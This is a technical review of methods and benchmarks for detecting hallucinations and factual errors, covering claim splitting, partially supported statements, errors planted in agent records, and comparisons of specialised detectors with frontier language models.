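*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes HallDetect, a detector that splits the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 chunks, up to 31 in total, and uses an entailment classifier to check each claim against every chunk. Small chunks make a contradiction in a single sentence easier to detect, while large ones can hold evidence from several places.

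The method has a weakness when checking a claim requires combining several pieces of evidence. Unless the chunks overlap, two pieces on opposite sides of the document's midpoint appear together only in the chunk that contains the whole document, where the classifier has to pick them out from all the irrelevant text.

Splitting the summary as well creates another compounding problem. One method in *LongNovel* breaks a summary into short segments, matches each with a passage from the novel, and accepts the summary only if every segment passes. If a summary has 20 segments and each correct segment has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, only 36% of correct summaries will pass.

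The effect depends on how reliable the judge is. With a source of 64,000 tokens, this method lowered DeepSeek V3's balanced accuracy from 68% to 51% but raised GPT-5.2's from 81% to 83%. *LongNovel* attributes the difference to accumulated errors, which fits DeepSeek V3's lower accuracy on sources of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens.

### Errors in an agent's planning and tool use

The evidence needed to check an AI agent's work is scattered across its record, which contains the user's request, the agent's plans, its calls to tools such as search engines or databases, the results, and a final answer. To find an error, a judge may have to compare a step with a request made many turns earlier.

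In an example from the instructions for the agent half of HaluCheck, a user asks for a flight from London to Paris, but the agent searches for flights from London to Berlin. The tool returns a flight, and the agent reports it as a flight to Paris. The final answer matches the request, so a judge that compares only those two will miss the error.

Qiu and colleagues took real agent records and used language models to alter one step in each, then updated the later steps so that the record stayed coherent. They planted three kinds of error:

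- In a planning error, the agent relies on an assumption that nothing in the record supports.
- In a tool-use error, it calls the wrong tool or gives it the wrong input.
- In a perception error, it misreads or leaves out part of a result. In one case, a database returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8.

A judge had to say whether a record contained an error and, if so, name the first faulty step. Detection and naming rates, averaged over the models, were:

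| Kind of error | Detected | First faulty step named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 73.3% | 45.5% |
| Tool use | 82.4% | 51.4% |
| Perception | 83.9% | 51.6% |

Planning errors were the hardest to detect. A judge can find a misread result by comparing two nearby steps, but no particular passage contradicts an unsupported assumption. The judge has to search the whole record to establish that nothing supports it, which is somewhat like finding an omission.

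The naming rates seem to count undetected errors as failures. If so, the models named the right step for about 62% of the errors they detected of each type (45.5 ÷ 73.3, for example). Planning errors would then be harder to detect, but once the models did detect one, they would locate it about as often as any other error.

Judges also became less reliable at identifying the first faulty step across the benchmark's tiers, with accuracy falling from 56.0% for Obvious errors to 47.2% for Moderate and 45.4% for Subtle. These results follow the intended order of difficulty, unlike the detection rates for HaluCheck's prose passages. One reason could be that Qiu and colleagues altered only one step per record, so a Subtle record had no extra planted errors to give it away. Later steps could still repeat the mistake, which gives a judge more chances to notice an error but doesn't show where it first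 occurred.

Accuracy, which also counts false alarms, was less impressive than the detection rates. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy in English, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest in Chinese, at 64.6%. The other 13 models scored between 46% and 55% in Chinese, close to chance. Accuracy over both languages averaged about 59%. If half the records were correct and the detection rates also cover both languages, the models must have flagged around 60% of correct records.

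Some of the planted errors may also be invalid. When people inspected samples, they judged 92.2% of the English alterations and 84.1% of the Chinese ones valid, compared with about 98% for prose. In one published planning error, the agent decides to look first at Australian films because an actor is Australian. It still searches for the actor's films in general, so it is debatable whether the agent made a mistake. Invalid alterations make detection look worse than it is, because a judge that correctly accepts such a record loses a point.

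A model's accuracy on HaluCheck's agent records also only weakly predicts its accuracy on natural errors. Qiu and colleagues ran the same models on 693 English records from AgentHallu, a collection of annotated agent records, and the two sets of accuracy scores had a correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.95 for English prose. Detection rates on the two sets of agent records had a correlation of 0.87, so the mismatch probably comes mainly from how often each model flagged correct records.

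## Statements that are only partly supported

All the evidence for a claim can be in one sentence of the source and still cover only part of the claim. An earlier example about the Harwick bridge, whose source gives cracked piers as the only reason for the closure, shows this:

> The bridge closed to lorries in 1987 because of cracked piers and a sagging deck.

Suppose a statement says that a bridge closed to lorries in 1987 because of cracked piers and a sagging deck. The source supports everything except the sagging deck, which it never mentions. Unlike a wrong date, this detail doesn't contradict the source, so a detector has to identify that evidence for it is missing while the rest of the statement matches.

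### How a yes-or-no verdict handles the middle

When the only labels are "supported" and "unsupported", both the detector and the annotator must choose one for a partly supported statement. If they choose differently, the detector's answer counts as an error, even if both interpreted the source in the same way.

Papers that check citations in AI-written text differ on how to count partial support. *InsightRAG* (2026) uses a judge to sort citations into fully supported, partially supported and unsupported, then counts the first two as "supported". *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) counts partial support as "not attributable". *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks medical claims against quotations from clinical guidelines, keeps partial support as a separate label but instructs its judge to give a claim less credit in unclear cases.

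The choice can completely change a result. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used language models to judge whether biomedical papers supported the claims that three AI models had cited them for.

| Model that gave the citations | Citations checked | Fully supported | Partly supported | Supported if partial support counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 79.7% |
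| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 43.3% |

DeepSeek-V4's citations look mostly good under one rule and mostly bad under the other. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so some of the partly supported claims may have full support in the body of the paper. The judges also disagreed. GLM-5.1 found no support for 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's citations, while Claude Opus 4.7 found none for 7.6%. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote doesn't settle such disagreements, because judges with different thresholds still need to be checked against labels known to be correct.

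The label "partially supported" has several meanings. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), which compares human judges with GPT-4o, a sentence has partial support if the source supports only some of its information. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), an answer with no false content is "partially supported" if it leaves out part of the reference answer, so the label is a test for omissions. *Verifiable by Construction* calls a claim "contradicted" if the source contradicts even one point in it. If the statement about the bridge had dated the closure to 1986, it would be contradicted under that rule but partly supported under the TREC one.

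### Three labels for Wikipedia sentences

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) pairs about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences with the web articles they cite. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into smaller claims, three on average. Paid workers labelled each claim as supported, partially supported or not supported, and highlighted the words that the article did not support. A sentence counts as supported if all its claims are supported, not supported if none of them has any support, and partially supported otherwise.

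| | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Smaller claims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

The unsupported part of a partially supported smaller claim was usually short, about 3 of 13 tokens. Ordinary Wikipedia sentences probably have better support than the table suggests, because Kamoi and colleagues removed sentences that a small model classified as fully supported. They also removed many claims that the workers disagreed on, so the most debatable cases of partial support are missing.

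Kamoi and colleagues trained models on all three labels but scored them only on whether they could tell fully supported claims from the rest. Partially supported claims therefore have no separate score. But partially supported sentences make up 82% of those that lack full support, so the scores for whole sentences mostly reflect how well models handle them.

In one test, the models received the relevant evidence and judged 100 whole sentences and 100 smaller claims:

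| Checker | Accuracy, whole sentences | Accuracy, smaller claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 77% | 92% |
| T5-3B, an older 3-billion-parameter model trained on the collection | 88% | 89% |
| People (on a separate sample of 50 sentences) | 92% | 94% |

GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on the smaller claims but was well below it on whole sentences. GPT-3.5 did worse than a program that rejected everything. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it correctly rejected only 10 sentences, while GPT-4 correctly rejected 59. The sample contained at most 78 sentences without full support, so GPT-4 caught at least three quarters of them and GPT-3.5 no more than about a sixth. Both models could have answered "partially supported", so GPT-3.5 did not accept so many sentences for lack of that option.

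### Judges that accept partial support

*AttributionBench* combines seven collections of claims and evidence, and its results suggest that GPT-4 also tended to accept unsupported claims unless it reasoned first. Annotators for one collection, Stanford-GenSearch, could choose "partially support", which Li and colleagues converted to "not attributable". Annotators for another, AttributedQA, had only two options. Half of the claims in each test set are attributable, so detection and false-alarm rates can be calculated directly from the published error shares.

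| Judge | Stanford-GenSearch: flawed claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | AttributedQA: flawed claims flagged | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 7% | 69% | 6% |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | 61% | 17% | 80% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 8% | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 after training on the benchmark | 87% | 23% | 83% | 15% |

Without reasoning, GPT-4 caught twice as many of the flawed claims in the collection that had no label for partial support as it did in Stanford-GenSearch. This fits the idea that it accepted partly supported claims, but the evidence in Stanford-GenSearch is also more than three times as long on average, which could make errors harder to find.

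On Stanford-GenSearch, reasoning mainly made GPT-4 flag statements more readily, and its d′ rose only from about 1.1 to 1.2. Training raised GPT-3.5's d′ more, from about 1.2 to 1.9. The training may have taught the model to compare details better, to follow the benchmark's rule on partial support, or both. When Li and colleagues instead prompted GPT-3.5 to check every factual detail, accuracy barely changed, mostly because the model made fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other.

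They then examined 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes and attributed 66% to a failure to handle fine detail. In one example, the evidence describes a man as a Party leader who seems to have fallen out of favour with the regime. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that he was an important member of the Party who "became a traitor", treating the loss of favour as treason.

Another 26.8% of the mistakes arose because annotators had seen more than the model, often the whole web page rather than an excerpt. Some of these are arguably not mistakes. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The evidence has the title of that season's article and says that "Pickler and her partner Derek Hough won the competition". The annotators had rejected the claim, apparently because the excerpt gives only her surname.

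### Splitting a text into single claims

The usual remedy for partial support is to check each fact separately. A well-known version is FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, describe its two steps:

1. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that should contain one fact each.
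2. A model checks each atomic fact, and the text's score is the share of them that are supported.

The statement about the bridge would score 75%, and the separate verdicts would show that the problem is the deck.

Kamoi and colleagues improved detection on Wikipedia sentences by splitting each one into smaller claims, having T5-3B check those claims, and combining the results. This raised the model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88, and from 0.88 to 0.90 for a version also trained on other entailment data.

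The method of combining the scores matters. One unsupported part is enough to deny a sentence full support, so the obvious choice is the lowest score. Kamoi and colleagues found that this was too sensitive to single mistakes by the splitter or the classifier, and used the harmonic mean, which low values pull down strongly. Suppose the three supported facts about the bridge each score 0.95:

| Score for the sagging deck | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
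|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary mean would accept the statement in both cases. The harmonic mean rejects it only when the classifier gives the deck a very low score. This prevents some false alarms but also lets through false details that look moderately plausible.

### What splitting loses

Splitting a text into separate claims for checking can change its meaning. Paid workers checked GPT-3.5's splits of 700 Wikipedia sentences and found mistakes in 8.6% of them. One sentence says that Elisabeth Murdoch set up a production company after she quit her job at a broadcaster. The split produced one claim that she set up the company and another that she quit, but dropped the word "after". If the sentence had put the two events in the wrong order, both claims would still have passed.

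Splitting a true sentence can also produce a false claim. One sentence in the workers' instructions describes a politician as the only member of a health insurance body to vote against a pay rise for its chief executive. A bad split produces the claim that she was "the only member" of the body. A detector that correctly rejected this claim would raise a false alarm about the original sentence.

Splitting leaves other claims without the context needed to check them. A claim that begins "The fresco is of figures" can't be checked without knowing which fresco it refers to. Kamoi and colleagues found that adding enough description to identify the fresco would make the claim long again and undo some of the benefit of splitting.

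The share of supported facts also depends on how the splitter divides the text. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give the example "The government presented new measures to stabilize prices", where the central bank actually introduced the measures. The splitter turns this sentence into three atomic facts, two of which mention the government, so one wrong name makes two of the three facts false.

### How false alarms add up

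Even with perfect splits, false alarms add up, as in the earlier example of a summary with 20 segments. Suppose a text contains 20 claims, one of them false, and the detector again has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct claim. It flags the whole text if it flags any claim. If it catches a false claim with probability d, it flags the flawed text with probability

1 − (1 − d) × 0.95^19

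As before, it flags 64% of fully correct texts. It flags the flawed text 92% of the time at 80% detection per claim, and 77% of the time at 40%.

Halving the detection rate for single claims lowers the rate for whole texts by only 15 percentage points, because the detector still flags many texts through false alarms on the other 19 claims. When it detects 40% of false claims, it misses the false claim in 37% of flawed texts but flags those texts anyway because of correct claims. A study that reported only the share of flawed texts flagged would count these as successes.

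The detector could flag claims less readily. To limit false alarms to 10% of correct texts, it would have to flag only about 0.5% of correct claims. If its ability to separate true claims from false ones (d′) stayed the same, the results would be:

| False claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Flawed texts flagged | Correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 92% | 64% |
| 47% | 0.5% | 52% | 10% |
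| 40% | 5% | 77% | 64% |
| 12% | 0.5% | 21% | 10% |

(The second row is the stricter setting of the detector in the first, and the fourth is the stricter setting of the one in the third.)

The gap between the two detectors is now 31 points instead of 15, which makes it much clearer that one is better. In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. If they cluster in certain texts, such as those that paraphrase heavily, the detectors will flag fewer correct texts than the table suggests.

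### Asking for a list of errors

A judge can also read the whole text without splitting it and describe each error it finds. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested this with the FINAL benchmark, which has 1,405 summaries and 2,131 errors described in plain language. They compiled it from an older collection of annotated summaries and found many errors that the original annotators had missed. Of 500 summaries labelled as consistent with their sources, 128 contained at least one error.

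Four models reasoned step by step and listed the errors in each summary. GPT-4o then matched each list with the annotators' list. In a human check, the matching had 95% precision and 92% recall.

| Model | Share of errors found | Share of reported errors that were real | F1 | F1 when checking atomic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 66% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 68% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
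| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 62% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54% | 59% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

For the last column, the researchers adapted FActScore so that the model described what was wrong with each atomic fact and then merged duplicates. The average F1 was 0.60 with free reasoning and 0.55 with atomic facts, and they conclude that free reasoning works better than this fixed procedure. But most of that difference comes from Gemini, and the two methods were about equal for GPT-4o and Llama.

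The models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. GPT-4o may also have had a slight advantage, because the annotators used it to suggest errors that the older collection lacked.

Asking for a list also helped the models detect whether a summary contained any error at all. They missed more flawed summaries when they gave only a yes-or-no verdict than when they listed every error and the researchers counted any non-empty list as a "yes". Summaries flagged by a direct verdict were more likely to contain an error, but F1 was lower overall. A judge asked for a single verdict may stop once a summary seems broadly right, while listing errors makes it check the details.

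### True statements that the source doesn't contain

For all four models, the most common kind of missed error was a true statement with no support in the source. Such statements made up 102 of a sample of 150 errors that GPT-4o missed. For example, a source describes a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid and returned samples to Earth. A summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, but the name doesn't appear in the source.

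That figure alone doesn't show that such errors are harder to detect, since they might be the most common errors in the benchmark. Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the added information with something similar but false, for example by changing the city in a summary to another in the same country. The detection rate for the altered errors was 88.1%. The source supported neither the true nor the false version, so a detector that followed its instructions should have flagged both.

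The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect because the researchers chose errors that a model had missed, and it might have caught some of them on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. But that is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to 88%. In a separate test, GPT-4o gave most of the true additions a high probability of being correct, which suggests that it accepted them because it had already learned them. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect when judges relied on their own knowledge over the reference answer.

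Whether a true addition matters depends on the purpose of the text. Naming the asteroid probably does no harm in a news summary. But adding standard advice that the doctor never gave to a doctor's note would make the record wrong, even if the advice was good.

### Inferences, slight changes and vague statements

A specialised detector had related problems. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about a billion parameters to check a summary while another model is still writing it. An unfinished sentence counts as supported if some sensible ending would make it supported.

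An early version repeatedly missed inferences that went beyond the source, slight changes to details, and generalizations with too little support. In one example, a summary says that three women were charged with attempting to join ISIS. In the source, three women were arrested on terror charges, but only one had tried to join ISIS, and the other two were accused of planning to build a bomb. The summary gets the number of women and the arrests right but extends one woman's charge to all three.

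To address these weaknesses, Harary and colleagues had an OpenAI model write summaries with subtle errors to use as extra training data. It followed four instructions:

- infer something plausible that the source does not state
- change a minor detail such as a date or count
- add an emotional or symbolic interpretation
- merge several facts into one inaccurate generalisation

The extra training raised F1 on unfinished sentences from RAGTruth from 44.7% to 47.6%, and on a second collection from 77.5% to 78.1%. These gains are small, so most of the difficulty remained. The final model did catch one error that MiniCheck missed, in a summary that called an arrested man a "US Army veteran". He had enlisted, but the army ended his enlistment before he began training.

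Harary and colleagues also examined 30 errors that the final model missed on RAGTruth. In 10 of them, the text shared much of its wording or structure with the source, which may be why the model missed them. It missed another 16 for no clear reason. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but overlap in wording is likely to be a problem whenever most of a statement is correct.

### Correct inferences that detectors flag

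The opposite mistake is to reject a statement that follows from the source. Of 30 false alarms that Harary and colleagues examined, 13 involved statements that required some inference, such as working out the order of events or a cause. Another 4 involved paraphrases that shared few words with the source.

Failed deductions were also one of the two most common kinds of false alarm in FINAL. For example, one source mentions a Japanese spacecraft and, in the next sentence, the Hayabusa2 probe. A model flagged the claim that Hayabusa2 was Japanese as unsupported by the source. In the other common kind, models flagged omissions from the summary, although the instructions were to check only what it contained.

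A stricter rule against unsupported inferences would catch more real errors but also reject more correct statements. People also disagree about which inferences are unsupported. Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 181 examples from their benchmark because the annotators could not tell whether a suggested error was real. In one, the summary called an accident "serious", while the source said only that the injured had needed hospital treatment.

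## Where specialised detectors and frontier models differ

Changing the prompt can make a frontier model judge inferences more strictly, but a specialised detector applies whatever rule its training examples implied. Those examples also determine which errors it is trained to find, which helps explain why small detectors match far larger models on some subtle errors and fall well behind on others.

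### From swapped words to connected facts

FactCC, introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), learned from errors that a program made by fixed rules:

1. The program takes a sentence from a news article as a correct claim.
2. It makes further correct claims by paraphrasing such sentences, using translation into another language and back.
3. It makes flawed claims by negating a sentence or swapping a name, number or pronoun. Replacement names come from the same article.
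4. BERT learns to tell the correct claims from the flawed ones, with the article as the source.

In one flawed claim, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) illustrates the pronoun rule with a sentence about Apple and "her new iPhone version". Both errors are noticeable without reading the article, so a detector could learn to recognise odd sentences without learning to compare a claim with its source.

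FactCC reached a weighted accuracy of about 73%, roughly 20 points higher than a BERT model trained on ordinary entailment data. But according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), it could not correctly classify highly abstractive summaries, which reword the source. This fits its training, in which every claim began as a single sentence from the article. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) adds that rules can hardly simulate every type of factual error.

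Training a detector on one kind of error doesn't guarantee that it will catch such errors elsewhere. FactCC's training included swapped entities, but it did poorly on BUMP, where more than a third of the pairs with a required error type had a wrong entity. BUMP's human-written errors probably fitted their sentences better than artificial swaps such as "coach Bordeaux".

*MiniCheck* replaced the rules with GPT-4, which followed a structured procedure to write realistic but difficult errors. The examples were meant to teach a detector to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. FactCC's swaps don't train the second skill, which a detector needs for claims like the one about the home town of the Harwick bridge's designer.

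In 2024, the 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact at one four-hundredth of the cost. Both kinds of detector now have successors, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

### A small detector on claims that need reasoning

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with 12 general models. They sampled claims from 14 collections, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, with extra claims from HoVer and CoverBench to test complex reasoning. After removing vague claims and near-copies of the source, they had 1,749, about half of them supported. They then corrected doubtful labels or removed the claims, which left 1,590.

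These are some of the macro-F1 scores on the cleaned collection:

| Detector | LLM-AggreFact collections | HoVer | CoverBench | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, with nine examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 87.9% | 78.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o, with nine examples | 89.5% | 85.4% | 78.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with nine examples | 76.1% | 70.7% | 63.7% | 73.9% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 86.7% | 76.8% | 60.0% | 81.2% |
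| ClearCheck 8B | 87.1% | 84.3% | 67.9% | 83.8% |

(The paper prints two different sets of scores for the separate collections. These are the ones that agree with its overall scores. "All claims" also includes 89 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims.)

MiniCheck trailed o1 by about 4 points on the LLM-AggreFact collections, 11 on HoVer and 19 on CoverBench. HoVer and CoverBench contained a third of the claims but accounted for nearly two thirds of the overall gap. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, did much worse than MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact and slightly better on CoverBench. MiniCheck's training therefore seems to have given it no advantage on CoverBench's tables and calculations.

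Seo and colleagues then tried to teach a small model the missing skill. They made 25,200 training examples as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 405B extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as that computers can execute programs.
2. It asks a related question, such as what a computer program is, and answers it from another article.
3. It repeats the process to build a list of facts, each with the articles that support it.
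4. It writes a claim that combines the facts.
5. For a flawed example, the procedure removes some of the supporting articles or changes a detail in the claim.

The researchers added these examples to 57,000 from ANLI, a collection of difficult entailment problems, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture. The resulting model, ClearCheck, narrowed the gap with o1 to about 4 points on HoVer and 11 on CoverBench. Llama 3.1 8B trained on ANLI alone scored 81% to 82% overall, about the same as MiniCheck, so the extra examples seem to have helped. But part of ClearCheck's lead over MiniCheck may come from its base model. When Seo and colleagues gave MiniCheck's base model the same training, it scored 82% to 83%.

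ClearCheck was also trained to write out its reasoning before answering, but it scored the same overall when it answered directly. The written reasoning can still help a person see where a verdict went wrong.

Large models made mistakes on small details too. Seo and colleagues examined 68 errors by four of them, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The models missed a fine detail of the claim in 47% of the errors and misread the evidence in 37%, while only 7% were numerical. The sample included only errors with convincing explanations, because the researchers had used three automated checks to discard the rest.

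### How strictness affects the comparison

The ranking of MiniCheck and o1 depended on the labels and the prompt. With the original labels and no examples in o1's prompt, MiniCheck was slightly ahead. With the cleaned labels, it was 4 points behind, and adding nine examples to o1's prompt widened the gap to more than 7 points.

Seo and colleagues removed 159 claims as ambiguous. These claims have no agreed answer, but they show how readily each detector accepts a doubtful claim.

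| Detector | Macro-F1 before cleaning | Macro-F1 after cleaning | Ambiguous claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4% | 81.2% | 56% |
| o1, no examples | 72.7% | 85.4% | 86% |
| o1, nine examples | not reported | 88.7% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 76.0% | 86.0% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nine examples | not reported | about 84% | 39% |

(The final score for Claude is a weighted average of its scores on the separate collections. The general models' acceptance rates combine the published rates for each kind of ambiguity.)

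The nine examples made both general models stricter, perhaps because six of the nine contained unsupported claims. This helped o1, which had been lenient, and seems to have hurt Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already about as strict as MiniCheck. So part of the apparent difference in ability between MiniCheck and o1 was a difference in threshold. Seo and colleagues tried four other sets of examples on four models and got similar scores, but they had made every set the same way.

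The detectors differed most on numerical precision. In 16 of the ambiguous claims, the answer depended on rounding or a similar question, such as whether "1000.3" can be written as "1000". MiniCheck accepted 5 of the 16, and o1 accepted 15 even with the nine examples. A detector as strict as MiniCheck might catch more small numerical errors but would also reject more harmless rounding.

The cleaning may have favoured the general models. Seo and colleagues reviewed a label only if at least one of four large models had given a different one, so a wrong label that all four also gave would have stayed in the collection. The human annotators also read a model's reasoning before they decided. The researchers left those four models out of the before-and-after ranking, but models like o1 may give similar labels.

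The selection also explains why o1's macro-F1 on the ambiguous claims was only 9.4%, compared with 30.9% for MiniCheck. Each of those claims was selected because a large model had rejected its original label. Like the summaries in FaithBench, they are a poor basis for ranking models similar to those used to select them.

*SEVA* (2026) describes a newer specialised detector that names the type of error and suggests a correction. Most of the detector's mistakes were false alarms. More training data would not necessarily fix this if the examples imply too strict a rule.

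### When the detector has to know the subject

Without a source to check against, a detector relies on the facts stored in its model, and larger models usually store more of them. On HaluCheck's Chinese prose, where 50% is chance, the accuracy of Qwen3 models rose from 52.8% with 8 billion parameters to 57.5% with 14 billion, 60.2% with 32 billion and 63.1% with 235 billion. Qiu and colleagues also had their 14 models write descriptions of real people and things in Chinese. The models that wrote more accurately tended to be better at locating planted errors (a correlation of 0.83).

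Medically trained models did worse than general ones on *MedHallu*, although training on a subject might be another way to supply the knowledge. Those models were trained in medicine, not in checking claims, so the result is weak evidence about detectors like MiniCheck.

Extra training on a subject seems more useful in programming. In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models on code with verified errors. Each of the 1,951 test items is a file with a gap and two ways of filling it, one correct and one flawed. The flawed version uses an invented method, parameter, variable or package import. For example, `df.remove_nulls()` looks like a normal command for cleaning a table in the Python library pandas, but it doesn't exist.

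Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the errors, and four other models judged them. Erfanian and colleagues kept items on which enough of the judges' verdicts were wrong. They then ran both versions of each file to confirm that the correct one worked and the flawed one failed with the expected error. Three human experts reviewed the items that passed.

Each of the eight models received the two versions separately. "Both right" is the share of items for which a model accepted the correct version and rejected the flawed one.

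| Judge | Flawed code flagged | Correct code flagged | Both right, all items | Both right, invented imports | Both right, undefined variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.6% | 20.9% | 52.3% | 48.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.6% | 5.9% | 77.9% | 65.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.5% | 3.8% | 82.8% | 67.9% | 94.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 87.0% | 1.2% | 85.8% | 80.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 91.2% | 3.1% | 88.2% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
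| Claude 4.5 Opus | 93.8% | 1.8% | 92.1% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The best and worst judges differ by 40 points in the share of items where they get both verdicts right. They differ by only about 21 points in balanced accuracy (96% and 75%), where an item with just one right verdict still gets half credit.

All eight judges did best on undefined variables, which a reader can find by searching the file for a definition. Spotting an invented import requires knowledge of which packages exist. In Erfanian and colleagues' results, imports were the hardest type for five of the judges, although the paper says they were hardest for all eight. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse on invented parameters, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did slightly worse on invented methods.

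GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming, beat the newer general model GPT-5.4 on every type of error, even though it had helped select the items, which should have put it at a disadvantage. It also beat the ordinary GPT-5.2 on all four types of error in each of the three selection rounds, although nobody had yet verified the labels in those rounds by running the code.

The comparison between companies is less fair. Three of the four judges used to select the items came from OpenAI and none came from Anthropic, so the items are more likely to expose weaknesses in OpenAI's models. An Anthropic model also wrote the errors, which may have made them easier or harder for other Anthropic models to recognise. Erfanian and colleagues did not test any detector trained specifically to check claims or code.

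### Fine-tuning, reasoning and web search

Qiu and colleagues tried three ways of improving closed-book judges on HaluCheck. They first fine-tuned two general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, into specialised detectors. Each of the three training sets (Chinese prose, English prose and English agent records) had 2,500 correct and 2,500 flawed examples.

The trained models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors in HaluCheck's own test set. On errors from other collections, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the other collections differ in their types of error and in the complexity of their contexts.

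A related explanation is that the models learned what HaluCheck's errors tend to look like. The training and test passages shared no facts, so training could not have supplied the facts needed to check the test passages. But the same three models wrote the errors in both sets and may have left similar traces in each. A test with errors that a fourth model planted in the same kind of passage would help separate the two explanations.

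The second method let five Qwen3 models reason before they answered. On average, they located and corrected more errors in passages about real things when they reasoned than when they didn't. In one case, a model's reasoning included the facts that Samsung televisions use the Tizen operating system and that webOS belongs to LG, which helped it catch a sentence that had swapped the two. In another, reasoning prevented a false alarm about a film's director.

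Reasoning also raised the detection rate on entries about things that don't exist and reduced how often the models answered "uncertain". This is weaker evidence of improvement because all of those entries are false. A model that simply flagged more entries would score higher, and there are no correct entries on which it could raise a false alarm.

Web search, the third method, generally helped more than reasoning. Weaker models gained the most but could still perform worse than the best models did without search. Qiu and colleagues point out that search results can be incomplete or irrelevant, and that weaker models may not use them well. Many of the test passages came from Wikipedia, so a search could return the original text. The judge would then only have to compare two versions of a passage, which is much easier than checking a claim against scattered evidence.

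### Why rankings change between benchmarks

Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a measurement of a detector and a benchmark together. The score depends on the errors in the benchmark, the labels, the unit the detector judges, the metric, and any conversion of the detector's output to the benchmark's format. Two scores are directly comparable only if all of these are similar enough.

They show how the choice of metric affects scores, using 154 texts in which several people had marked the errors. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and scored them against all the other people's marks combined. For the same marks, the average score was 0.07 when the boundaries had to be identical, 0.57 when the metric measured shared characters, and 0.75 when a mark only had to lie inside a marked region.

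According to Belikova and Rykov, training a detector for a task often improves its accuracy on similar data but makes it less adaptable to other subjects, units and definitions of an error. HaluCheck's fine-tuned models fit this description, as does Aarnes and Setty's number-checking model, which got worse on VitaminC.

A specialised detector can therefore lead on a benchmark that resembles its training data but fall behind on another with the same kind of error. General models can also change rank between benchmarks, as o1 did, but a few examples in the prompt can shift their threshold without further training.

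### Which kind of detector leads on each kind of error

The clearest direct comparisons come from tests with very different models and dates:

| What makes the error subtle | Leader | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| An altered number | Specialised | Qwen3-8B, trained on altered numbers, caught 97% of changed values and GPT-5.4 Pro 90%. False alarms on correct rewrites were 9% and 20%. |
| Several steps of inference | General | o1 beat MiniCheck 7B by 11 points on HoVer and 19 on CoverBench. |
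| A very long source | General | At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 83% and MiniCheck-7B 31%. |
| Partial support | Mixed | T5-3B beat GPT-4 by 11 points on whole Wikipedia sentences and lost by 3 on smaller claims. |
| A swapped name | Not compared | Ma and colleagues tested no language models as judges, and Doddapaneni and colleagues tested only such judges. |
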